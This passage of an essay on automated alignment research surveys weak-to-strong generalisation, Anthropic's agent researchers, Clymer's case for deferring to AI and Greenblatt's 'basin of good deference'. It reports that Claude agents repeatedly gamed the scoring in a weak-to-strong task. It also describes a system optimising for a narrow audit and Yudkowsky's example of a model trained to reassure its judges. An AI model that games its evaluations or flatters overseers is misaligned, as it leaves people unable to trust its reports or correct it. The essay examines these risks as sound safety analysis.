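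In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues came closer to the case of one system aligning a more capable successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Claude Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit, which covered only the ten failures. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment.

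These results support Carlsmith's optimism about experimental research. They do little to weaken the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already identified the ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark for agents to optimise. Their earlier blog version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

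### From work people can check to work they cannot

When no test exists for a task, people might train an AI system on tasks they can check and hope it does equally well on the others. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check the predictions. But if those tests do not measure honesty, the system could become excellent at predicting their results and still design bad experiments.

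Bowkis and colleagues also reject a more general reason for optimism, that AI systems have already become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing. People can recognise good writing, so developers could train the systems on people's judgements of it. Success at writing is therefore little evidence that AI systems will become good at tasks that are hard to supervise.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this kind of transfer under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. To test whether people could train a system more capable than themselves, they used a weak model in place of the people. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With the best training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it did not simply copy the mistakes. It probably already had most of the ability it needed and could work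 out the task from the flawed answers.

Researchers measure success at this by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered three quarters of the 20-point gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced that agents had worked on this problem too. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers had recovered 23% in seven. According to an unsigned summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, the agents repeatedly gamed the scoring and their gains did not generalise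 beyond the laboratory. If so, the 97% may be better evidence about one experimental set-up than about how to supervise a more capable system.

Even a good result of this kind would not settle whether people can trust AI systems with work that people cannot check. Researchers could calculate the share recovered only because they had the correct answers. People's mistakes may also differ from a weak model's. Burns and colleagues warned that a very capable model might imitate human mistakes especially easily because it has learned from so much human writing.

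### Clymer's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Deference means relying on an AI system's judgement where no person can check it. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer discusses when this would be reasonable. He thinks people need only replace human researchers with AI agents that are at least as trustworthy, and can then leave later problems to those agents, including how to align systems far more capable than humans.

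Clymer would trust an agent with this work if it was not pretending to be aligned, looked very competent and safe, and seemed likely to stay that way without human supervision. Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI system to make good ones. He imagined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, running an essay contest on what it was getting wrong, with judges who always gave the prize to someone who said the risk from AI was even smaller than the funder thought. A system trained on the judges' decisions would learn to reassure them.

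Clymer agreed that training agents to repeat people's current opinions about alignment would work badly. He proposed training them to imitate how people improve their opinions over time. Developers would check whether an agent changes its mind in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and is not seriously misaligned, he expects that after a lot of thinking it would reach conclusions about as good as people would reach with much more time.

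This is a better answer than training on opinions, because the agent could come to disagree with its judges. Developers could also test part of it, for instance by giving an agent the evidence scientists had at some past date and seeing how it responds to later discoveries. But judges who prefer reassuring conclusions may also rate the reasoning behind them more highly. Good reasoning about questions with known answers would also have to carry over to questions without them, which is the generalisation problem again.

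Clymer illustrated how trust could pass from one system to the next by imagining simulated copies of Yudkowsky. If people trusted each copy with three months of work, a group of copies might do what one copy would do in six months, and a new copy could learn from the group. This is a form of capability amplification. A commenter objected that some work cannot be divided this way. Clymer conceded that the method was probably very inefficient, and said he had used it because it was simple to describe. He expected AI systems to find better methods.

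The copies might also become less reliable over time. Clymer suggested using a varied group, whose members would fail in slightly different ways and could correct one another. This would work only for failures that the copies do not share, and simulations of one person would probably share many.

### A basin of good deference

Ryan Greenblatt describes a more ambitious form of deference in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. AI systems would do almost all the work of developing and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers such as other AI projects, and make strategic decisions. He thinks this would be very risky and that having more time would be much better. He proposes it mainly for cases where developers are rushed and cannot get that time.

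Greenblatt hopes the first systems will not have to be perfect. If they were aligned, competent and wise enough, they would make their successors better in all three respects, and those successors would do the same. He calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "Basin of Good Deference".

The starting point is important because flaws can shrink or grow with each generation. For example, if each system passes on only 80% of its flaws, about 11% of the original flaws remain after ten generations, but if each successor has 120% as many flaws, the number grows more than sixfold. Real flaws do not change at a constant rate, and a single serious one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

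Greenblatt recommends deferring first to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because these are easier to oversee and less likely to have hidden aims. People could also defer only partly at first. For example, if AI systems could do the technical research but had poor strategic judgement, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems improved. Carlsmith notes that people could watch fully automated research and intervene only when they saw a problem. This would still fall short of what he calls "hand-off", where people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe.

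Staying in the basin would take effort, which Greenblatt calls a tax. The effort might be negligible, or it might take ten times as much work to keep the systems trustworthy as to make them more capable. Developers who faced dangerous competitors might not have time for that. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small lead over these dangers, such as one month. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easy it is to enter.

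Greenblatt's estimate applies only if the first systems are good enough, and people would have to judge whether they are. He sets aside the question of hidden aims and admits that the other qualities they need may be hard to evaluate, even for the AI systems themselves. The most important of these is skill at making later deference go well, an open-ended task whose results people cannot effectively check.
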